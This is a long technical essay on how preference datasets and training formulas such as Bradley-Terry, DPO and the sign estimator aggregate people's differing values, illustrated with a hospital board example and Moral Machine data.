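PLURAL starts with survey answers that often express degrees. Suppose two respondents both call work very important, but one calls leisure rather important and the other calls it not at all important. The language model that writes their triplets is given these answers, but its instructions tell it to "take sides" and to argue strongly for both the preferred and the rejected answer. A second instruction asks it to make each one longer and more convincing. Both respondents end up with five triplets in which a forceful case for work is preferred to a forceful case for leisure.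 The model may invent a harder dilemma for the second respondent, so the wording can preserve some of the difference. But the triplets contain no measure of strength, and a mild opinion produces as many of them as a strong one.

Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the conversion preserved people's values. A simple statistical model identified which of five countries a respondent came from 89% of the time using the original survey answers and 78% of the time using the triplets, compared with 20% for guessing. Respondents within each country also differed from one another about as much as before, relative to the average difference in each dataset. But the check treated every survey answer as a separate category, so "very important" was as far from "rather important" as from "not at all important". It also divided all the differences by their average, which is itself a normalization and hides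 any overall loss of strength.

The triplets do carry information about direction. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small Llama model on one country's triplets at a time and compared it with that country's profile in GLOBE, a separate study of managers' values. Training reduced the model's average error by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. In 66% of blind comparisons, evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged the trained model's answer more typical of their country than the original model's. But the models for different countries remained similar, showing only about 18% of the variation between the countries' actual profiles. A different training method preserved 30%, so the data are not the only cause of the similarity.

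Indifference causes a similar problem. PRISM's participants could give two answers the same score, and in one analysis Kirk and colleagues used a five-point threshold for ties. Community Alignment's annotators had to choose one of the four answers, and every triplet in PLURAL has a winner, even if the respondent gave a neutral survey answer.

Forced choices would do little harm if indifferent people chose at random, because their choices would roughly cancel out. But if they tend to pick the longest or first answer, their choices add up. A large group that hardly cares can then outvote a small group that cares a great deal, and both groups' choices look the same in the records.

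### When designers average the answers

When several people rate the same answer, dataset designers often publish only a combined score. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) criticize this practice in *Position*. They note that HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, originally gave only the mean of five people's scores, though its makers later released the individual ones. A mean of 3 can come from five people who all gave a 3, or from two who gave a 1, one who gave a 3 and two who gave a 5. Nobody in the first group feels strongly about the answer, but four people in the second group do, and they disagree about whether it is good.

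As with the hospital's raw figures, people who use more of the scale have more influence on the average. Suppose one annotator rates the first answer 5 and the second 1, while three others rate them 3 and 4. The first answer has the higher average, 3.5 to 3.25, although three of the four annotators preferred the second.

Xu and colleagues report that more than 30% of the examples in the HelpSteer2 and MultiPref datasets contain disagreement, and that fewer than a quarter of these cases are pure errors.

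Pooling groups can hide disagreement in the same way. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the share of a population that gives answer $y$ to question $x$ as

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_g w_g\,P(y \mid x, g)$$

where $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population. If a developer pools the records without adjustment, each group's share of the records takes the place of $w_g$. In their example, 80% of one group and 20% of another prefer option A, and the groups are the same size. A model that reverses the two groups' preferences still matches the overall figure of 50% perfectly.

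PRISM provides a real example of an average that hides a minority's loss. Kirk and colleagues simulated different samples of 100 Americans choosing one model for everyone. When all 100 were white, the average result for the US sample appeared better than when the 100 were representative, but non-white participants were worse off. No model could please everybody, since even the most popular one would be an American participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three randomly chosen others.

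### What the documentation should state

All three datasets link each record to an individual, so developers can give countries or people different weights from those the designers chose. But they need to know what those choices were, and Xu and colleagues cite a recent analysis which found that the makers of major language models almost stopped reporting on their annotators after 2022. The documentation of a preference dataset should state:

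- whose preferences the data should represent, and whether the parties are people, countries or traditions;
- how many people from each group took part, how the designers recruited them and which targets they missed;
- the typical and the highest number of records per person;
- who wrote the prompts, which subjects they avoided and what share of the records each subject has;
- which models wrote the answers, under what instructions, and how often each group's views appeared among them;
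- whether people could record the strength of a preference, the importance of the question, a tie or a dislike of every answer;
- for synthetic data, how many records each original response produced and what happened to mild or neutral responses;
- the individual judgments behind every average, with anonymous identifiers;
- the weight each group has if a developer pools the records unchanged.

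## How training turns comparisons into influence

Two groups can supply equal numbers of records on the same questions and still differ in how much they influence the trained model, because the formula a developer uses to fit the records treats strong and weak preferences differently. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of machine-learned methods for collective decisions, describes such formulas as implicit voting rules, which developers adopt even when they mean to stay neutral.

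### Fitting one reward to everyone's choices

The most common formula is the *Bradley-Terry model*. It assumes that people choose somewhat inconsistently, but less so the more one answer is worth to them than the other. If answer $a$ is worth $u(a)$ to someone and answer $b$ is worth $u(b)$, she chooses $a$ with probability

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \sigma\big(u(a)-u(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

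She chooses $a$ 50% of the time when the difference is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 99.3% when it is 5. If all the records came from one person, a developer could infer her utilities from her choices.

Developers pool records from many people and fit a single reward model, with rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With only two answers, $\sigma$ of the fitted difference in reward equals the share of records that favour $a$. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the utility of a "mythical user" who best explains everybody's choices. A newer method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), uses the same formula to adjust the language model without a separate reward model. Gölz and colleagues treat the two methods as equivalent.

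Suppose people ask a language model for help with planning a funeral. One answer recommends waiting a week so that distant relatives can attend, and the other asks about religious requirements first. The first answer is shorter, so 70% of people mildly prefer it (+1). The other 30% belong to traditions that require prompt burial and strongly oppose it (−10). The average utility of choosing the first answer over the second is

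$$0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 10 = -2.3$$

But the share of choices in its favour is

$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-10) \approx 0.512$$

so its fitted reward is about 0.05 higher than the other answer's. The reward model favours the answer that is worse on average.

Even a lead this small can determine what the language model does. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that later training can magnify small errors in the rewards. Developers usually train the model to maximize the reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. The smaller the penalty, the more a difference in reward matters. If the original model gives the two answers equally often and the penalty has a coefficient of 0.01, the lead multiplies the odds that the model recommends waiting by $e^{0.047/0.01}$, or about 110. The trained model then recommends waiting 99% of the time.

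If the 30% opposed the first answer more strongly, valuing it at −1,000, the average utility would fall to −299.3, but the reward would stay at about 0.05. These people already choose the other answer practically every time, so their choices cannot show that they care even more. By contrast, if the mild supporters' preference rose from +1 to +2, they would choose the first answer more consistently and the reward would rise to 0.48.

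Pooled fitting differs slightly from a majority vote, however, because the mild supporters choose against their own preference 27% of the time. They therefore need to make up about 68% of the population to prevail. At 60%, the first answer would win only 44% of the comparisons and get the lower reward. Their inconsistency thus provides some information about how little they care, and more careful annotation would remove that information. If everybody always chose the answer they preferred, the first answer would win 70% of the comparisons and its lead in reward would grow to 0.85.

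### Ranking answers by how often they win

With more than two answers, the result also depends on which other answers people see. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that pooled fitting ranks answers by their average chance of winning against the alternatives, which is a form of the Borda count. They assume unlimited data and comparisons between uniformly random pairs. Apart from a small penalty that keeps the rewards finite, the fitted rewards make each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

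$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a,b)$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of choices that favour $a$ over $b$. The left side grows with $r(a)$, so an answer with more wins gets a higher reward.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a consequence with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue last. Three rank blue first, red second and green last. Red wins seven of the individual comparisons, blue six and green two, so red gets the highest reward although most people prefer blue. Without green, blue would beat red by three to two. A developer can therefore change which of two answers gets the higher reward by adding a third that hardly anyone wants.

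One proposal is to replace the Borda count with *maximal lotteries*. This rule selects the answer that beats every other by majority vote, if one exists. Otherwise it picks at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery beats it. It would choose blue whether or not green was available, but this is an improvement only if you think the majority should win. If the two people who prefer red care a great deal and the other three hardly care, red would produce more total utility. In the funeral case, a maximal lottery would always recommend waiting, because that answer wins 51.2% of the comparisons.

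Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case in which how much people are affected matters more than how many prefer each option. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Most users gain slightly, while poorer students miss advice they need to afford college.

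The reward model cannot distinguish these users because it never receives their incomes. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information *hidden context*. They propose predicting a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one score. A wide distribution indicates to the developer that people may disagree. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When given *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around safety training, the model was much less likely to prefer harmful answers under a cautious rule that penalized disagreement. For the funeral question, a wide distribution could show that the first answer is divisive, but not that its opponents have more at stake than its supporters.

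The same paper shows that ordinary regression on people's utilities would recover the average, even with hidden context. But a developer would need numerical utilities from everyone, and would then have to work out whether one person's 80 means the same as another's.

### How influence grows with strength

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, work out what pooled fitting does to each person's utilities. As in the linear model used by Wojtowicz and colleagues, each answer has a list of features and person $i$ has a list of weights $\theta_i$. If $x$ is the difference between two answers' features, the person's utility difference is $x\cdot\theta_i$. Fitting a single list of weights $\hat\theta$ requires

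$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(x\cdot\hat\theta)\,x\big] = \mathbb{E}_i\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(x\cdot\theta_i)\,x\big]$$

so that the fitted choices match the real ones across the features. If $x$ follows a normal distribution centred on zero, a standard identity called Stein's lemma turns each side into a sum of weight lists. Proposition 1 of the paper then follows:

$$\hat\theta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_i\big[w_i\,\theta_i\big], \qquad w_i = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma'(x\cdot\theta_i)\big]$$

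Here $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic curve. It is 1/4 when both options are equally likely to be chosen and almost zero when one is nearly certain to be. The factor $w_i$ therefore shrinks as a person's preferences strengthen.

Aouad and colleagues go further and claim that $w_i\theta_i$ tends to zero as preferences grow without limit, so that the people who care most have almost no effect on training. This is wrong for normally distributed features. The following calculation isn't in the paper, but follows from its formula.

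Let $s$ be the standard deviation of a person's utility differences over the comparisons. The factor depends only on $s$, because $x\cdot\theta_i$ follows a normal distribution with that standard deviation. After multiplication by the factor, the person's utility differences have a standard deviation of

$$I(s) = s\;\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma'(sZ)\big]$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. This is her influence on the pooled fit.

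| Strength of preferences, $s$ | Factor | Influence, $s \times$ factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.236 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.151 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.091 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.39 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.40 |

The influence does not tend to zero, even though the factor does. Someone with strong preferences is nearly certain about most comparisons and unsure only about near-ties. As her preferences get stronger, the share of near-ties shrinks in proportion to $1/s$, and so does the factor. Her utilities grow in proportion to $s$, so the product of factor and utilities approaches $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. The limit would be zero for a single comparison with a fixed difference in features, because the slope then falls exponentially.

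Even in the funeral case, which has only one comparison, the strong opponents affect pooled training, reducing the first answer's lead from 1 to 0.05. But once their opposition is strong enough to make them choose consistently, any extra strength has no effect.

Training in effect divides each person's utilities by a number that is about 4 when $s$ is small and approaches $2.5s$ when $s$ is large, with the change centred around $s = 1.6$. For weak preferences, influence is therefore about $s/4$, and training adds people's utilities nearly as they stand. For strong preferences, dividing by a multiple of the standard deviation amounts to variance normalization. Between these extremes, the formula acts like the floor that keeps a nearly indifferent community from gaining full influence. Someone whose preferences are ten times as strong as another person's has ten times the influence if both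 are nearly indifferent, 1.9 times if their values of $s$ are 10 and 1, and almost no advantage if both values are far above 1.6.

Suppose equal numbers of people from the hospital's three communities compare answers about how to run a hospital. Suppose also that the answers vary independently, and by the same amount, in how strongly they support each of the three rules. If the communities' weights are the original figures, $s$ is 5 for A, 5.4 for B and 5.8 for C. Adding their contributions gives −0.03 for the faster release of the dead, +0.09 for the meat-free kitchen and +0.41 for the prayer room. These totals have the same signs as the results of variance normalization.

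| A's figure for rule X | Raw total for X | Contribution to the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | −1 | −0.027 |
| +10 | +4 | −0.010 |
| No limit | No limit | −0.003 |

The reward model therefore opposes rule X however much prompt burial matters to A. If all the original figures were a tenth as large, training would be closer to simply adding them, and doubling A's figure would be enough to make the model favour the rule. How much A's stakes count depends on where the communities' preferences lie on the logistic curve.

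### Choice noise as the common unit

These calculations assume that a utility difference of 1 means the same for everyone. In the Bradley-Terry model, it means choosing the preferred answer 73% of the time. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the assumption explicit by dividing the difference in reward by a noise scale $q$:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{q}\right)$$

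Multiplying the rewards and $q$ by the same positive number doesn't change any choice probability, so we can infer only the ratio of preference to noise from choices. In the paper, $q$ varies between prompts, but the same problem arises if it varies between people.

Suppose a member of A and a member of C have equally strong preferences, but C's member is tired or reading in a second language, so her choices are twice as noisy. The model then treats her preferences as half as strong. Likewise, an attentive annotator with mild preferences can look more committed than a distracted one with a great deal at stake. A developer who gives everyone the same noise scale has already chosen an exchange rate between their utilities, but that rate has little to do with how much they care about burial or prayer.

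### Repeated choices and response times

If each person supplies only one comparison, even unlimited data may not reveal the average utility. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) therefore studies how many times the same user would have to compare models on the same task. Repetition shows how consistently each person chooses, and so how large her utility differences are relative to the noise in her choices.

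Repeating a comparison is least useful when the preference is strong. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone with a utility difference of 5 chooses against her preference about once in 150 comparisons, while someone with a difference of 10 does so about once in 22,000. No survey could tell them apart by counting these choices, and people would start remembering their earlier answers long before they had made enough comparisons.

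Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, instead use how long people take to choose. They assume a *drift-diffusion model*, in which evidence for the two answers builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a boundary, $+b$ for one answer or $-b$ for the other. The drift, or average speed of this build-up, is the utility difference $v$. If the developer ignores response times, this model gives the same choice probabilities as Bradley-Terry, with the $+b$ answer chosen with probability $\sigma(2bv)$.

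With $b = 1/2$, the choices match those in the funeral case. Mild supporters take 0.23 units of time on average and strong opponents 0.05, so the opponents decide more than four times as quickly. If their opposition doubled, their average time would halve, although their choices would hardly change. Response times can therefore distinguish strong preferences from very strong ones. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time and prove that the weighted choices recover the average utility difference, even when each anonymous person chooses only once. In their tests on synthetic data and on a dataset of choices between rewards at different times, the method nearly matched an ideal version that knew the boundary.

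The method still needs a common unit, so it assumes that everyone has the same boundary, which Echenique and colleagues note is equivalent to assuming the same noise scale. If members of A deliberate longer over every decision, they will seem to care less. Reading two long answers also takes time unrelated to preference. The paper discusses adjustments for both problems, but standard preference datasets don't yet record response times, so nobody has shown that the method works for judgments of language models' answers.

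### How much average utility training can lose

Gölz and colleagues calculate how badly pooled comparisons can mislead a developer. They define *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the model that training produces, in the worst case. Everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person chooses $a$ over $b$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(a)-u(b)))$. A larger $\beta$ means more consistent choices. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

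$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers. This is about 1.08 for $\beta = 1$ and 5 for $\beta = 10$.

The proof balances a small group with strong preferences against a large group with weak ones. With $\beta = 10$, about 4.8% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 95.2% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The small group almost always picks the special answer when it is offered, and the large group picks almost at random, so every comparison splits evenly. The special answer's average utility is 0.048, about five times the 0.0095 of each other answer, but the developer sees only the even splits and cannot tell which answer is the special one.

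*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this bound. It searches for a model whose answers win at least half the time on average against those of any other permitted model. Reward-based training can do worse. Without a penalty for departing from the original model, its distortion can reach about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, but never exceeds $D(\beta)^2$.

Reward-based training can do much worse still when it has to stay close to the original model. Suppose 9,998 of 10,000 people value answers $a$, $b$ and $c$ at 0.1, 0 and 1, while the other two value only $b$, at 1. With $\beta = 10$, $b$ beats $c$ slightly more often than $a$ does. If nearly every comparison involves $c$, $b$ gets a higher reward than $a$. If the original model almost never gives $c$ and training must keep it that way, training favours $b$, although $a$ has about 500 times the average utility of $b$. Gölz and colleagues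 prove that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with $\beta$. Pooling can therefore favour a tiny minority as well as a majority, depending on which answers are compared.

These examples are worst cases, not estimates of what happens in practice. The ratio also depends on where each person's utility scale begins. Adding 1 to every utility in the balanced example would leave all the choices the same but reduce the ratio from 5 to 1.04. The difference between the answers would still be 0.038.

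Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the errors of pooled training by asking how total utility would change if the developer gave slightly more weight to one person's choices on one question. At the fitted solution, these effects average to zero, but maximizing total utility would require every effect to be zero. So some people's answers should get more weight than they do, and others less.

### Following the majority on each comparison

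Aouad and colleagues propose a simple change to the fitting formula. Their *sign estimator* disregards the size of each majority and selects rewards that agree with as many recorded choices as possible. This recovers the right ranking if people's utilities are symmetric around the average, meaning that each departure from the average is as common as an equal departure in the opposite direction. The answer that most choices favour then also has the higher average utility.

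Pooled fitting can fail even under this condition. In one of the paper's examples, half the people give two features weights of 2 and −1, and the other half give them 0 and 1. The average weights are 1 and 0, so the second feature shouldn't matter. But the people with weights of 2 and −1 have stronger preferences, so their factor is smaller. By Proposition 1, pooled fitting then gives the second feature nearly a quarter of the first one's weight.

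To test the sign estimator, Aouad and colleagues used 200 simulated people based on real Americans' answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer over another, across 43,834 pairs from an Anthropic dataset about helpfulness. The researchers fitted utilities to these probabilities and treated those utilities as the truth. Standard training favored the answer with the lower average utility in 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator did so in 8%. When the researchers increased the variance of people's utilities twelvefold, these error rates rose to 18% and 11%.

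The improvement doesn't depend on perfect symmetry, since the simulated preferences didn't satisfy the symmetry condition. But it came from a language model's predictions about mostly everyday questions, not from real people with deep religious disagreements. In the funeral case, the sign estimator still selects waiting, because 51.2% of choices favour it. The typical asymmetric case has a small group with a great deal at stake and a large group that hardly cares, so the guarantee doesn't apply where a developer would most want it.

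### Modelling strength and setting weights openly

*Mixed logit direct preference optimization*, or *MixDPO*, represents preference strength explicitly. Standard DPO multiplies every difference in reward by the same number $\beta$. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, instead learn a distribution of $\beta$ and average over it:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\sigma(\beta\,(r(a)-r(b)))\big]$$

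They trained two small language models on PRISM, Community Alignment and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. Aggregate performance on one model, Pythia-2.8B, improved by up to 11.2 points over standard DPO. On PRISM, the same model also showed a clearer preference for the answers people had chosen, averaged equally across demographic groups.

Despite these gains, MixDPO doesn't measure anyone's stakes. It learns a single distribution of strengths for the whole dataset and doesn't link each strength to a person or question. Two records with the same difference in reward therefore have the same effect on training, even if one comes from someone who hardly cares. The averaged curve also still passes through 50% when the rewards are equal, so for the two funeral answers, any positive $\beta$ gives a higher reward to the one that wins 51.2% of the time.

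Developers can also set people's weights openly. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, do this when deciding whose preferences to check with human labels and whose to leave to an AI system's predictions. Their method, *Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition* or WAPA, gives each simulated person a score $U_i$ that is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels for her preferences. It then chooses the human labels that maximize

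$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

where $w_i$ is the person's weight, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant and a lower $\rho$ gives more priority to people whose labels are inaccurate. In the main experiments, some runs doubled the weights of a chosen group and set $\rho = -5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. With these settings, the same small improvement counts about 2.5 times as much for someone with a score of 0.7 as for someone with 0.9.

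Ding and colleagues tested the method on artificial personas and simulated label collection using existing data. With human labels for 20% of the comparisons and AI predictions for the rest, the method closed 75% to 86% of the gap in prediction accuracy between training only on AI labels and training only on correct labels.

WAPA can compare people easily because label accuracy is measured in the same unit for everyone, but accuracy doesn't measure how much is at stake for them. An AI system might predict perfectly that someone opposes a late burial, giving her the highest possible score, even though the finished model still recommends waiting a week. A wrong label about a recipe also lowers the score as much as an equally wrong label about a funeral. The weights $w_i$ could reflect stakes, but a developer would need separate evidence to set them.

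Another option is to fit one reward model for each tradition and combine the rewards, but this again requires choosing their scales. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines two automatic rewards, one based on agreement among a model's answers and the other on the model's certainty. When the researchers added the rewards before normalizing, the certainty reward had roughly ten times the effect of the agreement reward, and accuracy fell. They therefore divide each reward by its standard deviation across the answers to the same prompt.

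This method, called narrow variance normalization, may work for combining two automatic measures of quality. But a developer who combines traditions' rewards should calculate each tradition's standard deviation once, over a broad set of prompts fixed in advance, so that a tradition's preferences about a recipe don't count as much as its preferences about a burial.

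## Testing whether the result depends on the method

A board or developer could reasonably have chosen a different formula, list of decisions or set of weights. Before acting on a result, it should check whether any of those other choices would have reversed the result.

### The checking procedure

For the hospital board, the check has six steps:

1. Before calculating anything, write down every formula, list of decisions and set of weights that some member would defend.
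2. Repeat the aggregation with each of them, changing one choice at a time and then several together.
3. Correct the figures for response styles where possible, and work out how large a remaining error would reverse each result.
4. Leave out each community in turn.
5. For each outcome, calculate how often each community gets its way, counting every vote by how much the community cares about it.
6. Publish all the results, including the conclusions that changed.

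The first step matters because a member who picks the alternatives after seeing the results can make her favourite rule look safe. The second step includes combinations of choices because one choice can change the effect of another. If the board weights the communities by membership, rule X fails under variance normalization (−0.22) but passes under range normalization (+0.41).

No correction for response style is complete, so the third step also includes calculating a *break-even point*, the smallest error in a community's scale that would reverse a result. On the raw figures, it is 20% for A's scale on rule X and 33% for C's scale on the kitchen rule. After variance normalization, these become 6% and 44%, and none of the board's information about the three communities is accurate to within 6%.

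### The hospital's results

The table gives each rule's total score. A rule passes if its total is above zero. All rows except the last two give the communities equal weight.

| Method | X: faster release | Y: meat-free kitchen | Z: prayer room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | −1 | +1 | +6 |
| Raw sum, with A at +10 | +4 | +1 | +6 |
| Majority vote without trades | fails, 1 to 2 | fails, 1 to 1 | passes, 2 to 0 |
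| Range | +0.38 | +0.14 | +0.63 |
| Mean absolute difference | +0.12 | +0.38 | +1.90 |
| Variance | −0.11 | +0.46 | +2.14 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | −0.49 | +0.58 | +2.53 |
| Variance, with a fourth vote on incense | +0.13 | +0.38 | +1.89 |
| Variance, after A splits in two | +1.89 | +0.46 | +2.14 |
| Variance, weighted by membership | −0.22 | −1.73 | +1.92 |

The data settle the prayer room, which passes in every row because nobody objects to it.

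The faster release of the dead passes in five rows and fails in five, so the results do not settle it. Defensible methods disagree, and the board cannot justify its decision by counting rows, because it could change the count by adding another version of range or variance normalization. For the same reason, the even split doesn't mean that the arguments on each side are equally good.

The kitchen rule passes in every row where the board adds up scores and gives B and C equal weight. It fails only in a majority vote and under membership weights. So for this rule, the board can mostly set aside the choice of formula and discuss how much weight a small community should get.

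### How often each community gets its way

For the fifth step, the board can add up a community's stakes in the votes that went its way and divide by its stakes in all the votes. For example, C has 4 at stake on X, 3 on Y and 3 on Z. If the board adopts only Y and Z, C gets its way on X and Z, so the result is 7 out of 10.

| Rules adopted | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y and Z | 0% | 100% | 70% |
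| X, Y and Z | 100% | 78% | 30% |
| Z only | 0% | 56% | 100% |

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) compares voting rules using a simpler measure, the share of decisions each voter approves of. It mentions weighting issues by importance as a possible extension. The hospital needs that extension because A accepts anything the board does about the kitchen or the prayer room. If Y and Z pass, A approves of two decisions out of three, the same share as C, even though A lost the only vote it cared about.

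However, the weighted measure should not be used to choose the best formula. It gives a community's position between its worst and best packages, which is its utility after range normalization, so the total over the three communities is highest for the package that range normalization selects. The measure is more useful as a record kept over many votes. A score of 0% after three votes may be bad luck, but a community that still has a very low score after ten years has good reason to complain about the method.

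### What the Moral Machine measured

The same checks can be applied to cross-cultural data from the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016 that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the groups' age, number, sex and social status, whether they were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve.

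For each factor, the researchers calculated an *average marginal component effect*. For age, this is

$$P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old})$$

averaged over the other features of the dilemmas. It came to 0.49. In the dilemmas about age, one group was always younger than the other, so the younger group survived in about three quarters of the choices.

This difference in choice rates does not measure how much people have at stake. Suppose that in one country three quarters of people mildly prefer to spare the young, while the rest believe deeply that the old deserve protection. In another, everyone leans slightly towards the young and chooses inconsistently. Both countries could have an effect of about 0.5, although people in the first have much more at stake.

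The effect also depends on which dilemmas people see. Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement that they left out some later dilemmas in which both groups were of the same type, such as men against men. Including these with equal representation would have halved the effects of five factors, among them age, and left the effect of number unchanged. Age would then have looked half as important relative to number, even though people's views were the same.

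To compare countries, Awad and colleagues chose to keep the 130 with at least 100 respondents and to standardize the nine effects, so that each score measures how far a country is from the average country on that factor. Grouping countries with similar scores produced a Western cluster, an Eastern one that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern one made up of Latin America and some countries with French influence.

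Standardizing this way applies variance normalization to issues instead of parties. National effects ranged from roughly 0 to 0.09 for letting the car stay on course, and from roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for sparing humans over pets. After standardization, both factors had the same spread, so they counted equally in the grouping. That is reasonable for finding similar countries, but it removes information about which disagreements are large.

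The project's website applies range normalization to each issue, rescaling the effects so that the country with the weakest preference gets 0 and the one with the strongest gets 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) later uses these scores as measures of preference strength for four countries. For sparing the larger group, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. Even the lowest national effect in the original data was roughly 0.4, which means that people spared the larger group about 70% of the time, so Japan's zero doesn't mean indifference.

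### Which findings survive the checks

Awad and colleagues ran many checks and found that the effects changed little with the order of the dilemmas, the side of the screen or the type of device. Most visitors were male, college-educated and in their twenties or thirties, so they also reweighted the American answers to match the census by age, sex, income and education. After that, only the preference for sparing pedestrians changed much.

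They described three ways to weight the countries: keep each country's share of visitors, count every country equally, or count countries by population. They called each of these "both justifiable and open to criticism", and did not reweight the countries. For some findings, the choice of weights does not change the direction of the result. People in every country analysed spared the larger group more often than the smaller one, so the average shows the same preference under any set of positive weights. This finding resembles the prayer room, at least for dilemmas of this kind.

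The preference for sparing the young appears in every country, but it depends on how researchers ask the question. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran several studies with a different format and concluded that the apparent wish to treat human lives unequally came from the trolley-style choice.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) combined 18.25 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors. It fits a list of weights to each person's choices, averages the lists and uses the average to decide new dilemmas. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studied this averaging in a model with two groups, each with its own list of weights, and found that the minority wins less than its proportional share of the disputed cases.

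The more the two groups disagree, the further the minority's share of wins falls below its size. In the model, a minority of 30% wins about 28% of disputes when the angle between the two lists is 60 degrees, but only about 13% when it is 150 degrees. If both groups misreport their preferences strategically and settle into a stable pair of reports, the majority wins every dispute.

Chandak and colleagues tested the aggregation on the real data by fitting one model to each of 197 countries and having these models vote on 100 decisions. They also trained a single model on 100 answers from each country. In 84% of the decisions, this model made the same choice as a simple vote for the most popular option, even though every country had contributed equally to its training data. Voting rules designed to give groups proportional influence over the whole series of decisions spread satisfaction more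 equally among the countries.

The researchers had to pick options that the countries disagreed about, because the countries had very similar preferences among randomly generated ones. So the voting rule probably matters little for many dilemmas. The researchers caution that none of this qualifies the models to make moral decisions.

### The Moral Machine and language models

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, put 460 such dilemmas to 19 language models in 107 languages. For each of six factors, they recorded how often a model spared one side, such as the young. They then measured the distance between the model's rates $p_m$ and the human rates $p_h$:

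$$\text{misalignment} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\big(p_{h,k}-p_{m,k}\big)^2}$$

The score can range from 0 to about 2.45. Only three models, all from Meta's Llama 3 family, scored below 0.6. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini did worst, largely because it almost always chose the same side, for example sparing humans over pets every time.

That result depends on what a model is supposed to do when people disagree. If people spare the young 75% of the time, a model gets a perfect score on age by doing the same, much as if it followed a randomly chosen person in each dilemma (random dictatorship). A model that always followed the majority would spare the young every time and be 25 points off, so it would count as less aligned under this measure. The measure also treats a ten-point gap on physical fitness as equal to a ten-point gap on the number of lives.

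Jin and colleagues averaged the scores across languages, weighting each language by its number of speakers. For most models, misalignment was almost uncorrelated with the number of speakers, so counting every language equally would probably give similar averages. They also reworded the dilemmas in five ways for two models and 14 languages. At least four of the five versions produced the same choice in 76% of cases, so the wording mattered in a substantial minority of them. Converting languages into countries added uncertainty, because the translations did not distinguish between, for example, American and British English.

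*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with a single worldwide list of nine effects. A model can move closer to that list but further from a particular country's views, so researchers who use such a score should also report the distance to each country or cluster.

### When the conclusion changes

If a conclusion changes with the method, the board can delay, let practice vary, compromise or make an openly political choice.

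Delay makes sense if the board can name evidence that might settle the matter. Better evidence of sacrifices might show that A has twice as much at stake as its figures indicate, far beyond the break-even point. But A's families keep burying their dead late while the board waits, so waiting favours B and C. A six-month trial of the rule, with a fixed date for the final vote, would share that burden and show how often faster release cuts a vigil short.

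Local variation is better still where it is possible, for instance if the mortuary can run two timetables. Variation between countries is less attractive when the local preference is unjust. Awad and colleagues found that people in countries with more economic inequality more strongly preferred to spare higher-status characters. A manufacturer that adapted its self-driving cars to each country would build that preference into them.

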